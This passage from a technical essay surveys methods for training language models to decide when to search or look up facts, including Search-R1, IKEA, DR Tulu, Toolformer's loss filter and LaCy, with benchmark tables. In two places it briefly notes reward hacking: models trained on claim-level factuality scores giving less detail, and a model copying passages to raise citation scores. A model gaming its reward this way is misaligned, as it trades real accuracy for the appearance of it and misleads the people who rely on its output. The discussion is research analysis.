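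The row with the database disabled tests whether loss masking kept facts out of the parameters. The model's score on T-REx was well below the standard model's, which suggests that it had memorised fewer facts. It still completed 38.5% of the statements, so it had learned some facts or could infer them from the wording. FactScore is harder to interpret. In Feldman and colleagues' version of this test, a new model with 360 million parameters scored 18.7 on biographies without its database, compared with 10.0 for the standard model, even though it did worse on most of the short-answer tests. The new model may have made vaguer claims that were easier to support.

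### Comparison with ordinary retrieval

A simpler alternative is to search Wikipedia once and put the results in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's original GPT-2 four 100-word passages this way and compared it with a lookup model of the same size.

| Model (355 million parameters) | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-2 with retrieved passages | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
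| Lookup model | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

Retrieval does much better on T-REx, probably because the search can find the exact sentence the model has to complete. The lookup model does better on biographies and rare subjects, where a single value is easier for a small model to use than 400 words of text. However, the two models had different training data, and GPT-2 had not been trained to use retrieved passages. A larger model trained to follow instructions would probably make better use of them.

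Feldman and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison, using models trained on the same text. Retrieved passages raised the standard model's score on TriviaQA to 42.5, while their new lookup model scored 36.9 without passages. On PopQA, the lookup model scored higher without passages (50.6) than the standard model did with them (33.9). Adding passages raised the lookup model's scores to 48.8 on TriviaQA and 51.8 on PopQA, so a model trained this way can still benefit from ordinary search. This comparison did not include biographies.

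### Which facts to leave out of the model

The annotation is meant to mark every fact about a particular entity, including facts that a model would learn easily anyway. Zhao and colleagues tested whether moving only the harder facts into the database would work better. They trained a lookup model and a standard model for one pass through the data, then compared their losses on the five tokens after each lookup. A large difference suggested that the standard model had trouble learning the fact. They then trained new models that kept different shares of the lookups, selecting those with the largest differences first.

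More lookups generally gave lower perplexity and higher FactScores, and performance on general language tests did not noticeably decline. Half of the lookups reduced the loss by less than 1.25, so a filter with a threshold near Toolformer's usual 1.0 would have removed many that were useful in this experiment. The two measures are only roughly comparable, because Toolformer compares one model's loss with and without a lookup result. The section on prediction loss discusses whether loss should decide which facts to look up.

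Keeping a fact outside the model also helps when the fact changes, because a developer can correct the database entry without retraining the model. The model's habit of looking up that kind of fact still works. To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues removed the entries for a set of invented authors. A statistical test then could not distinguish the model's answers about these authors from those of a model that had never seen the deleted facts.

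A rule based on entities and relations suits biographies, which consist largely of dates, places and jobs. It is less useful for an article on the causes of a war, where much of the information can't be expressed as a single value. The models are also very small, and their scores on general language tests are not far above chance, so damage to more advanced abilities might not show up.

### The 2026 follow-up

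Feldman and colleagues use short pieces of text as database entries instead of values for named relations, so the entries can cover more kinds of facts. The model also no longer writes a query. When it produces the opening marker, the program finds the closest entry using the model's internal state at that point, which is a list of numbers. During training, the model learns to make this state similar to the representation of a question whose answer is the missing fact.

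Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 60,000 documents, and two smaller models learned from these to annotate the rest. A check of 790 of the resulting annotations, done mostly by Claude Opus 5, found that 76% were fully correct and that the smaller models had missed only 19 of 723 facts. But they also marked many phrases that were not facts, which teaches a model trained on the annotations to look things up unnecessarily. The database built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, and a larger one that includes general web pages has 2.2 billion.

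For comparison, Feldman and colleagues rebuilt the original method with more training text and the same architecture as the new one.

| Model (360 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia) | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.0 | 46.3 | 16.2 | 7.5 |
| Original method, rebuilt | 22.9 | 47.4 | 26.6 | 15.6 |
| New method | 34.2 | 47.4 | 46.5 | 31.4 |

The new method did much better on biographies and questions. Both lookup methods still beat the standard model on FactScore in a test with all 183 people and a different grader. On T-REx, however, they beat it by only about a point when the program did not force a lookup.

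Feldman and colleagues then forced a lookup before every answer, while still letting the model form its own query. The T-REx score rose from 47.4 to 53.0, and a smaller model's score rose by 9.3 points. So even models trained from the beginning to look up facts often fail to do so where it would help. But with a model trained on web pages as well as Wikipedia, forced lookups corrected 101 answers on PopQA and made 63 correct answers wrong.

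Most of that model's errors came from lookups that returned the wrong information, though, rather than from poor timing. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, such lookups caused 32 of the 45 wrong answers, and another 12 came from a lookup that was missing or aimed at the wrong fact. When asked who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its screenwriter. When it was forced to do a lookup before answering, the lookup returned the right name.

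## The view that reward for the final answer should teach searching

The Cornell models often failed to start a lookup where one would have helped, even though their training text marked where lookups belong. Supporters of the fifth view would leave these places unmarked. They let the model attempt a question many times, searching at any point, and reward the attempts that end in a good answer. If searching at a certain kind of point tends to lead to right answers, the model will learn to search there more often.

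Jin and colleagues argue that supervised methods depend on good examples of searching, which are hard to obtain in large numbers. *ReSearch* (2025) likewise gives the model no worked reasoning to imitate, and lets it decide when and how to search as it thinks through the problem. An outcome reward, which depends only on the finished answer, also trains every part of the skill at once, because the model can lose its reward through a badly worded query or a misread passage as well as through a missing search.

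### How Search-R1 learns from right answers

Search-R1, the system that Jin and colleagues built, repeats four steps.

1. The program gives the model a question and a short instruction. The model should reason first, search if it lacks some knowledge, as often as it wants, and mark its final answer. The instruction recommends no strategy, because Jin and colleagues wanted to see what the model would learn by itself.
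2. The model starts writing. Each time it completes a query, the program inserts three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and lets it continue. If the model produces neither a valid search nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. Researchers call the whole attempt, with its mixture of reasoning, queries and passages, a rollout.
3. The program compares the final answer with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Searching earns nothing by itself.
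4. An update makes the model's own tokens more probable in rollouts that did better than expected and less probable in those that did worse. Loss masking leaves out the retrieved passages, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

"Better than expected" needs a baseline. One algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward. Another, GRPO, runs the same question several times and compares the rollouts with each other:

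*advantage = (reward for this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Suppose the model answers "Where was Joe Biden born?" four times. Two rollouts search and answer "Scranton", and two answer "Wilmington" from memory. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the first two rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. Training then makes every token the model wrote in the successful rollouts more probable, including the marker that opens the search.

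If all four rollouts answer "Scranton", two with a search and two without, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about whether the search was necessary. A plain outcome reward therefore encourages searches that help and discourages searches that hurt, but has no effect on searches that don't change the answer.

### Results on seven sets of questions

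Jin and colleagues trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The other five test sets measure whether the skill carries over to datasets not used in training. Questions in the last four test sets in the table require several facts. Scores are the percentage of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models that exactly match a correct answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
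|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 13.4 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| Retrieve passages with the question | 34.9 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Prompted to search while reasoning (IRCoT) | 22.4 | 47.8 | 30.1 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 | 23.9 |
| Prompted to search while reasoning (Search-o1) | 15.1 | 44.3 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 20.6 |
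| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.8 | 35.4 | 12.1 | 21.7 | 25.9 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 53.9 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |

Search-R1 did best on every set. Prompting a model to search as it reasons worked worse than retrieving passages at the start, so the benefit came from training the model to search, not merely from letting it search. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Search-R1's average ranged from 35.0 to 43.1, depending on the algorithm and on whether the model had already learned to follow instructions. Even the lowest average was higher than that of every other method in the table. When Jin and colleagues removed the loss masking, the best version's average fell from 43.1 to 34.3.

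The smaller models gained less. The two versions of Search-R1 with 3 billion parameters averaged 30.3 and 32.5, compared with 27.0 for ordinary retrieval. The weaker version scored only 4.9 on MuSiQue.

The fine-tuned baselines are easier to beat than they look. The reinforcement-learning baseline could not search, and the supervised one apparently answered from memory too, since it did worse on PopQA than the untrained model. So the comparison does not show whether outcome rewards teach searching better than the labels used in Self-RAG and similar systems.

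During the first 100 training steps, the model's output got shorter as it dropped filler words, and the reward rose slightly. After that, the model searched more and more often, and the reward rose much faster. One would expect this when the reward doesn't penalize searching and nearly all the questions ask for a specific fact.

Training of this kind can require hundreds of thousands of search requests, which is expensive with a commercial search engine. ZeroSearch replaces the engine with a language model fine-tuned to write both useful and misleading documents, and gradually lowers the quality of the documents during training. When this simulated search engine had 7 billion parameters, models trained with it did about as well as models trained with a real one.

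### A reward that favours memory

Plain outcome rewards don't discourage needless searches, so some developers add a reward term that does. *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents IKEA, a system that is meant to answer from memory when it can do so correctly and search otherwise.

A rollout in the wrong format receives −1. Otherwise the reward depends on the answer and the number of searches, with a maximum of three:

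*right answer: 1 + 0.6 × (1 − searches ÷ 3)*

*wrong answer after at least one search: 0.05*

*wrong answer without a search: 0*

A right answer therefore earns 1.6 from memory, 1.4 after one search, 1.2 after two and 1.0 after three. The 0.05 encourages the model to try a search when it can't answer.

We can work out from this when one search is worthwhile. Let *m* be the chance of a right answer from memory and *s* the chance after one search. The expected rewards are 1.6*m* and 1.4*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*), so the model should search if

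*m < (0.05 + 1.35s) ÷ 1.6*

If searching gives the right answer 80% of the time, the model should search only when its chance of answering correctly from memory is below about 71%. A plain outcome reward would favour searching whenever that chance is below 80%.

The choice of training questions also affects how often the model searches. Huang and colleagues had the model answer each question several times from memory, called it "easy" if at least one answer was right and "hard" otherwise, and trained on equal numbers of each. In a test, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.49 searches per question when trained only on easy questions and 1.44 when trained only on hard ones. The answer key used to sort the questions therefore influences how much the model searches, although no question is labeled as needing a search or not.

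The next table shows results averaged over four datasets. "Search-R1" here is a version that Huang and colleagues trained themselves. All the models except the one in the last row had already learned to follow instructions.

| Model | Searches: easy | Searches: hard | Right: easy | Right: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 3 billion parameters | 1.60 | 1.68 | 64.1% | 27.7% |
| IKEA, 3 billion | 1.05 | 1.10 | 70.4% | 26.5% |
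| Search-R1, 7 billion | 1.81 | 1.89 | 61.8% | 28.2% |
| IKEA, 7 billion | 0.67 | 1.14 | 70.3% | 29.8% |
| IKEA, 7 billion, from a base model | 1.01 | 1.08 | 71.7% | 30.5% |

Search-R1 searched almost as often on easy questions as on hard ones. On the easy questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, the larger version searched 2.67 times on average and got 35% right, while the untrained model got 52% right from memory. Huang and colleagues wanted to prevent this kind of harm.

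IKEA reduced the number of searches by about a third in the smaller model and by half in the larger one. But only one of the three IKEA models in the table clearly searched less on easy questions. The other two searched about once on nearly every question, so they had learned to stop after one search more than to skip searching when they could answer without it. Huang and colleagues also used the 3-billion-parameter model to sort the test questions, so the sorting is only a rough guide to which ones the larger model could answer without searching.

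IKEA's instructions tell the model that skipping searches is preferable, so the wording could partly explain why it searches less. A further test kept the instructions but removed the extra term from the reward. The smaller model's searches rose from 1.07 to 1.86 per question, while its accuracy barely changed (48.4% with the term and 48.6% without). The term reduces searching, but IKEA's higher accuracy must have another cause, perhaps the instructions or the mixture of questions.

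Removing only the 0.05 lowered the reported average accuracy to 43.2%, but that figure seems to contain an error. One of the eight scores averaged is 0.21, where similar models score about 21. Correcting the decimal point would raise the average to about 45.8%.

### Too many calls and too few

Chen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, object that most work on efficient tool use tries only to reduce the number of calls. Their system, Tool-Light, can use a search engine and run code, and they want it to avoid needless calls without skipping necessary ones.

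Tool-Light has no reward formula. It learns from pairs of its own attempts through preference optimization, the method that Kim used for search routing:

*loss = −log σ(β × (rise for the preferred attempt − rise for the rejected attempt))*

Each "rise" is the increase in an attempt's log-probability since this stage of training began. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets the scale. The loss falls as the preferred attempt becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

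The lesson about tool use comes from how Chen and colleagues choose the pairs. They first fine-tune the model on existing examples of tool use, then let it attempt questions that it had failed without tools. In the first round, the preferred attempt is generally a correct one with the fewest calls, and the rejected attempt is a wrong one with more calls. In later rounds the rule depends on how often the model succeeds:

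| Question | Preferred attempt | Rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right | Correct, with fewer calls and low entropy | Wrong, with the most calls |
| Usually wrong | Correct, with the longest reasoning | Wrong, with the shortest reasoning |

The second row is meant to stop the model from giving up too early, but it rewards long reasoning, which only indirectly encourages more tool calls.

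With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Tool-Light averaged 58.0 over ten sets of mathematical and factual questions. Tool-Star, an earlier system whose fine-tuning data Tool-Light reuses, averaged 56.6, and Search-R1 averaged 45.6. Search-R1 had no training in mathematics, but Tool-Light still led it by about nine points on the four factual sets.

Chen and colleagues measure needless calls by dividing the score on each question by the number of calls and averaging the results. Tool-Light reached 0.44 on this measure after two of the later rounds. With five rounds, the measure fell to 0.36 and the average score fell to 54.1, so repeating the procedure does not keep improving the model. The measure can also rise because the answers get better, even if the number of calls stays the same.

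The "necessity" score, which is meant to measure missing calls, compares Tool-Light with other methods. It rises when another method made more calls than Tool-Light and was wrong, and falls when another method made fewer and was right. It does not count cases where another method made more calls and was right, which are the clearest sign that Tool-Light missed a call. The evidence that Tool-Light avoids needless calls is therefore better than the evidence that it makes the necessary ones.

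Other developers reward extra searching. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists ReZero, which rewards the model for trying another search, and DeepDiver, which gives a bonus for extra search calls. *OpenFC* (2026), a fact-checking system, gives a bonus of up to 0.15 for efficient tool use, but only after more than three calls, so the model can't earn it by stopping early. These rewards all adjust how much a model searches over a whole attempt, whereas information-gain rewards, such as those in *OASES* (2026), score each search separately.

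### Why long texts need a different reward

A biography of Joe Biden has no single correct version, so an exact-match reward would be zero for almost everything the model wrote. A claim-by-claim score such as FactScore could be used as the reward instead, but such scores favour short texts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model trained on them can exploit this by giving less detail. If the model leaves out every fact it would have to look up, the reward won't teach it to search.

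Claim-by-claim checking is also slow, because each claim needs its own evidence and training requires many thousands of texts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the work by training one small model to extract claims and another to judge them from memory. The judge learns from verdicts that a larger model reached using Wikipedia. But a judge without search has knowledge gaps of its own. *OpenReward* (2025) therefore gives the judge a search tool, arguing that errors in long texts are subtle and that a judge without evidence may respond to fluency or length.

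The other alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular question that a language model uses to grade the finished text. A rubric can reward coverage and explanation as well as accuracy, but writing one requires knowing what a good answer contains. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats finding that out as a research task in which a model searches before it writes the criteria.

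### DR Tulu

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to research questions and write long answers with citations. Its main reward is

*rubric score = sum of (weight × grade) ÷ sum of the positive weights*

The judge grades each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and faults have negative weights. Suppose a rubric for Biden's biography weights his birthplace at 2, an account of his first presidential campaign at 2, and copying from sources at −1. A text that gives the birthplace, half explains the campaign and copies a passage scores (2 + 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5.

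Before training, a program searches the web for each question and a language model writes the first criteria from the results. During training, the language model compares several of DR Tulu's answers and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, if DR Tulu starts copying passages to improve its citations, a new criterion can penalise that. The program keeps the criteria that best separate good answers from bad ones. DR Tulu also receives smaller rewards for format, search and citations.

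Shao and colleagues fine-tuned DR Tulu on 16,000 examples in which GPT-5 demonstrated the reasoning, searches and answers, and only then trained it with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning helped considerably, but it worked less well than when the model was first fine-tuned on even 5% of the examples.

The tests use four sets of open-ended questions about science, health and general topics.

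| System | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with ordinary retrieval | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
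| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

Reinforcement learning added 11.7 points to the score the model had reached by learning from GPT-5's examples. Search-R1's low score suggests that training on short answers does not carry over to reports, although Search-R1 also started from an older model and gives no citations, which count toward the ScholarQA score. The gain does not depend on a powerful judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote the criteria and graded the answers, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when OpenAI's models did this work.

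In a shorter experiment, models trained with criteria based on a web search scored slightly higher (56.7) than those trained with criteria written from memory (55.6) or with one general rubric for all questions (54.8). The source of the criteria also mattered in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where a rubric writer trained by reinforcement learning gave better results than general rubrics written by people or rubrics from GPT-5.

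These scores measure the quality of the report, so better coverage, organisation or citations can raise them without changing when the model searches. DR Tulu adapts its choice of tool, using paper search for 90% of its calls on ScholarQA and general web tools for about 55% on DeepResearchBench, but it finishes searching before it writes the final answer. It can therefore learn from the reward when it has enough material to start writing, but not when to pause mid-sentence, such as after "Joe Biden was born in", to look up the town.

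*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar mixture of rewards and gives the weights:

*reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search*

The search term encourages sufficient use of the tools. Timing can affect the reward only through the quality of the finished report.

### A training recipe disclosed in 2026

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model after pretraining, describes how its developers taught the model to search. The model answers factual questions that require several steps, with up to 100 tool calls per attempt in training and 200 in evaluation. A language model judges the final answer.

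The developers wanted to reward research rather than recall, so an attempt can earn a positive reward only if it includes at least two successful tool calls. Malformed calls reduce the reward by up to half, and running out of budget without an answer lowers it by 0.1. A model that correctly names Biden's birthplace from memory would get no positive reward under this rule, whereas IKEA's reward would give that answer the highest possible score. The rule makes sense for questions chosen to need research, but it cannot teach the model when to skip a search.

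## Does a fall in loss show that a search was needed?

Toolformer's loss filter scores each search separately and needs no answer key, whereas an outcome reward gives a whole attempt a single score. The filter can also catch errors that confidence triggers miss, because a model that assigns high probability to a wrong birthplace has a very high loss on the true text.

### Right or wrong, sure or unsure

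The table gives invented probabilities for four states a model could be in after "Joe Biden was born in". Suppose a search result always brings the probability of "Scranton" to 0.95 and leaves the probabilities of later words unchanged. Suppose also that a confidence trigger starts a search if the model's most likely town has a probability below 0.5. The filter score is the loss reduction on "Scranton" multiplied by the first token's weight of 1/3.

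| Town the model would write | Its probability | Probability of "Scranton" | Filter score | Loss filter, threshold 1.0 | Confidence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scranton, sure | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Drop the call | No search |
| Scranton, unsure | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 | Drop the call | Search |
| Wilmington, unsure | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | Drop the call | Search |
| Wilmington, sure | 0.98 | 0.005 | 1.75 | Keep the call | No search |

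The two rules give the same result only when the model is confident and right. When the model is confident but wrong, the filter keeps the search that corrects the error, while the confidence trigger doesn't search. The trigger does search when the model is unsure but would have written the right town anyway.

The filter does worst when the model is unsure and wrong. A search would replace the wrong town with the right one, but its score of 0.75 is below Toolformer's usual threshold for searches. A threshold of 0.5 would keep this search, but it would also more than triple the number of Wikipedia searches in the training data, and some of the extra ones would be useless.

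The comparison favours the filter in one respect, because the filter uses the true next words, which are not available to a confidence trigger or to the model after training.

### Results that lower the loss without informing

One of Toolformer's searches was useless but still got a fairly high score. A web page had the headline "Catch this fast train to success!", and the model searched for "Fast train success". The search engine returned a passage about a 1971 single called "Fast Train". The page continued "Don't wait weeks and", which has nothing to do with the song, but the loss still fell by 0.92.

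The passage and this continuation share only the word "and", so copying probably doesn't explain the fall, and Schick and colleagues offer no explanation. Perhaps the menu text at the top of the page ("You are here: Home / Featured") made further menu text more likely, and a passage of ordinary prose raised the probability of an ordinary sentence. Copying could cause the filter to make mistakes on other pages. If a page copies a sentence from Wikipedia and the search returns the same sentence, the loss falls for every word in it, including words that carry no fact.

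Toolformer's usual threshold of 1.0 excludes the song, but no single threshold would exclude it and keep every call that Schick and colleagues marked as useful. Two of the useful calls they show scored lower than the song. One translated a Portuguese headline (0.70), and the other looked up the date before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" (0.33).

They also argue that some useless calls in the training data can help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly, but none of their experiments tests this. Scoring each call again with the result of an unrelated search would be a simple check on the filter. If the loss falls about as much, the information in the real result can't be the reason.

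### Questions written in hindsight

The model that proposes searches for Toolformer's training data has the whole passage in its prompt, including the text after each proposed search. That later text affects the position of the search as well as the question, because the program chooses positions using the probability the model assigns to the marker that opens a search.

The filter subtracts any help that the question alone gives, but it does not correct for the model's ability to aim the question at exactly the right answer. The score therefore probably overstates what the model would gain from a search it had thought of by itself.

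Not every call depends on hindsight, though. The highest-scoring query among the published examples, "War memorial Flodden", uses only words that appear before the call. Fine-tuning may also reduce the problem, since the trained model reads only the preceding text, which makes it hard to learn questions that this text does not suggest. Zhao and colleagues discard the lookups that are hardest to predict from the preceding text. Toolformer could do the same, or it could hide the continuation while the model proposes a call and use it only to compute the loss. The model would then propose more useless searches, but the filter would be scoring searches that the model could make while writing.

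### Loss on someone else's text

The filter measures loss on a sentence from a web page, but the model might have written a different sentence. After "Joe Biden was born in", it could have correctly continued with "1942" and would not have needed the town.

The text before the search differs too. In a long answer, the model wrote that text and may already have made errors, whereas the text on a web page is usually written by a person and contains none of the model's own mistakes. If early errors lead to later ones in biographies, as Min and colleagues suspect, some of the places where a model most needs to search will follow mistakes that it never saw in the training pages.

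One reply is that many facts stay the same whoever writes the sentence. If the model mentions Biden's birthplace, it has to name the town, so its loss on "Scranton" in someone else's sentence is a reasonable test of whether it can. This argument works for names, dates and places, but not for the wording around them. Developers could instead let the model write its own continuation and check whether it is true, but that would require an answer key or a judge, which the loss filter doesn't need.

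### More than one good continuation

Even one word can have several good alternatives. "The cat" and "The time" are both sensible ways to begin a sentence, so the second word will have a high loss whichever one the page uses, even though a model that writes the other has made no mistake. *LaCy* (Ujváry, Béthune and colleagues, 2026) concludes from cases like this that loss alone cannot identify the words a small model should leave to a more reliable source.

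This objection applies more strongly to high loss as a signal than to a fall in loss. A search result will rarely help the model predict that the page continues with "cat", so the loss stays high and Toolformer's filter drops the call. The problem remains when several true facts would fit. Pittsburgh is known as "the Steel City" and "the City of Bridges". If the model was about to write the second name, it did not need to search. But if the page uses the first name, a search that returned that name would still lower the loss, and the call could enter the training data.

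### The acceptability test

The LaCy paper, first released in February 2026 by a team from Apple and the University of Cambridge, proposes checking whether the model's next token is acceptable, instead of whether it matches the original text. A token is acceptable if the resulting statement keeps the original's meaning and is factually and logically consistent with it. For example, where an article says that Entre Campos station is part of the Yellow line of the Lisbon metro, "metro" is an acceptable token in place of "Yellow". It would be unacceptable to call Alan Turing an English "linguist" instead of a "mathematician".

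Ujváry and colleagues tested a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 112 Wikipedia documents, about 44,000 tokens. At each position they recorded the model's most probable next token and asked a frontier language model whether it was acceptable. They also marked which tokens in the original text carried facts, using spaCy, a program that analyses grammar, and some additional rules.

As the loss rose, the model's choice matched the original token less often, for both factual and other tokens. But where the loss was high, the model's choice was much more likely to be unacceptable if the original token carried a fact. The pattern was similar at an earlier stage of the model's training.

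A language model judged which continuations were acceptable, and the paper mentions only an informal manual check of its verdicts. A true continuation also counts as unacceptable if it changes the meaning. Writing "1942" where the page has "Scranton" might therefore fail the test even if it is true, so the objection about someone else's text still partly applies to acceptability.

### How LaCy chooses where to call

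LaCy combines the grammar program with the model's loss:

*call at a token if spaCy marks it as factual and its loss is among the highest in the batch*

The batch is the group of texts that the model processes in one training step. spaCy and the added rules mark about 25% of tokens as factual. These include names, dates and some nouns, such as a person's profession, but only at the first mention, since the model can copy later mentions from the text. Ujváry and colleagues set the loss cutoff so that the model learns to call at the 60% of factual tokens with the highest loss, which make up 15% of all tokens. At those tokens, the model is trained to write a call marker instead of the original token. For instance, if "Salzburg" has a high loss after "Mozart was born in", the model learns to write the marker there. It learns all other tokens normally.

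They trained models with 334 million parameters from scratch on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, going through the text roughly 16 times. These small models call a larger language model, Llama 3.2 1B, instead of a search engine. The larger model reads the text so far and usually supplies one token. The small model therefore doesn't write queries or interpret results, which makes it easier to study when to call. But the larger model often supplies false facts, and the biographies it writes on its own have a FactScore of only 34.2.

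### What LaCy gained

The main comparison includes three other ways of training a model to call.

- The "loss-based" model learns from call markers placed at random. This gives the marker a roughly constant score, and the model calls when no other token scores higher.
- Rho-1 compares the model's loss with that of a reference model trained on more data. It calls on the tokens where the first loss exceeds the second by the least or falls below it.
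- The "LLM judge" model learns from the GPT-4o-based annotations that Zhao and colleagues used for database lookups.

Two other methods use a small model with ordinary training. One calls at random, and the other calls when the model is about to write a factual word and gives it a low probability. Every method that calls does so on about 22% of tokens, so call frequency does not explain the differences in FactScore.

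| Method | FactScore |
|---|---|
| Never call | 15.9 |
| Random calls, ordinary training | 19.0 |
| "Loss-based" calls | 19.4 |
| Low confidence in a factual word, ordinary training | 20.5 |
| Rho-1 and LLM judge | 21.0–21.6 |
| LaCy | 22.7 |
| Larger model writes everything | 34.2 |

LaCy beat its closest rival by only about one point on 183 biographies, which would be weak evidence by itself. But it also had the highest FactScore in two other comparisons, one with models of 1.3 billion parameters and one where the models learned to call on 10% of tokens instead of 15%.

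LaCy came first again when the calls went to Qwen 3 32B with the person's Wikipedia article in its prompt. This is the closest version to a real search, although the team supplied the right article for all but a few people. LaCy scored 31.7 with this help, compared with 79.0 when Qwen wrote the whole biography. The words that the small model wrote itself still caused many errors.

LaCy gained 6.8 points over never calling, but random calls alone gained 3.1, because a better model wrote about a fifth of the text. The "loss-based" model did only 0.4 points better than random calls. Despite its name, it was not trained on calls chosen by loss, and it works more like a confidence trigger than like Toolformer's filter.

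Rho-1 depends on the difference between two models, so it is not a simple test of high loss either. None of the methods makes its calls on the 15% of tokens with the highest loss, factual or not, which would have been the most direct test of the claim that loss alone is insufficient.

Ujváry and colleagues did run the opposite test, training a model to call on randomly chosen factual tokens regardless of loss. The model had a lower FactScore than LaCy. With calls disabled, it answered more factual questions correctly than LaCy, which suggests it had used more of its limited capacity to memorise facts. Loss therefore adds something to the grammar program. The acceptability test suggests that the grammar program also adds something to loss, but we can't tell how much that improves the biographies without the missing comparison.

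LaCy learned to make the more valuable calls first. Making calls on 22% of tokens raised its FactScore by 7.5 points over the same model with no calls. Increasing that share to 80% added only another 2.9 points.

### Low loss did not mean better biographies

The paper also compares each model's FactScore with its loss on new Wikipedia text. The two were not correlated, whether the loss was measured on all tokens, only the tokens where a model called, or only the other tokens. Ujváry and colleagues explain that models trained to call at different tokens learn to predict different things, so their losses are not comparable.

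This is a good reason not to use loss to choose between finished models of this kind. It is weaker evidence against the loss filter, which compares a model's loss with and without a search result at the same place in the same text.

Ujváry and colleagues describe their work as an exploratory pilot study. They say the model sometimes tries to write facts when it should make a call, and think this is mostly due to small-scale training. The grammar rules also found only about two-thirds of the factual tokens in two articles that the team annotated by hand. Wikipedia suits the method because a single name or date can be right or wrong by itself. Correctness in mathematics or computer code often depends on the whole text, so they expect those fields will need other signals.

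### What loss can establish

A large fall in loss shows that the call's result made the next words on the page easier to predict than they were from memory or from the question alone. To conclude that the model lacked knowledge, we also need to know that those words state a fact with only one true answer and that the page is right. "Scranton" meets both conditions, but "Don't wait weeks and" doesn't state a fact.

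Developers could therefore count the loss reduction only on factual tokens. LaCy does not test this, because its rule depends on the loss before the model gets help rather than on how much the help reduces it.

A small fall in loss is less informative. The model may already have known the fact, but the search engine may also have returned the wrong page, or the result may have been useful only later in the paragraph. The model may also have been unsure and wrong, as in the Wilmington example. So the filter dropping a call is not good evidence that a search at that point would be useless.

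An experiment without any training could show how well the filter works. Researchers would choose several thousand points in existing biographies, hide the text that follows and have a model propose a search at each point. They would then measure how much the real search result lowers the loss on the original text, and how much an unrelated result does. The model would also write its own continuation several times with the real result and several times without it, and the researchers would check each claim against a reference source, as FactScore does.

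The filter is a good substitute for checking answers if large loss reductions mostly occur where the search turns false claims into true ones. If they are just as common where the model was already writing something true, the filter mostly selects searches that help the model match the page's text.

A second experiment would test whether better training examples lead to better writing. Researchers would train copies of one model on equal numbers of search calls, selecting the calls for each copy in one of four ways: at random, by loss reduction, by loss reduction on factual tokens alone, or by checking that the search corrected an error. Each copy would then write the same biographies with the same number of searches. If filtering by loss did no better than random selection, it would not justify the extra computation. If training on checked corrections did much better than both loss rules,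 developers would have a good reason to create an answer key.

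## Can a model notice a missing fact before writing it?

Unlike the loss filter, a model writing a new biography can't use the words that come next. At "Joe Biden was born in" it has only the text so far and its own internal computations to go on. Whether that is enough depends on three separate claims:

- The model's internal state contains a signal of ignorance, meaning that it differs according to whether the model has learned the fact.
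- The signal is present before the model writes the fact's first token.
- Training can make the model act on the signal, by searching or at least by leaving the fact out.

A model might well have the signal but only show it too late, or show it in time and write the wrong town anyway.

### Signs of ignorance inside the model

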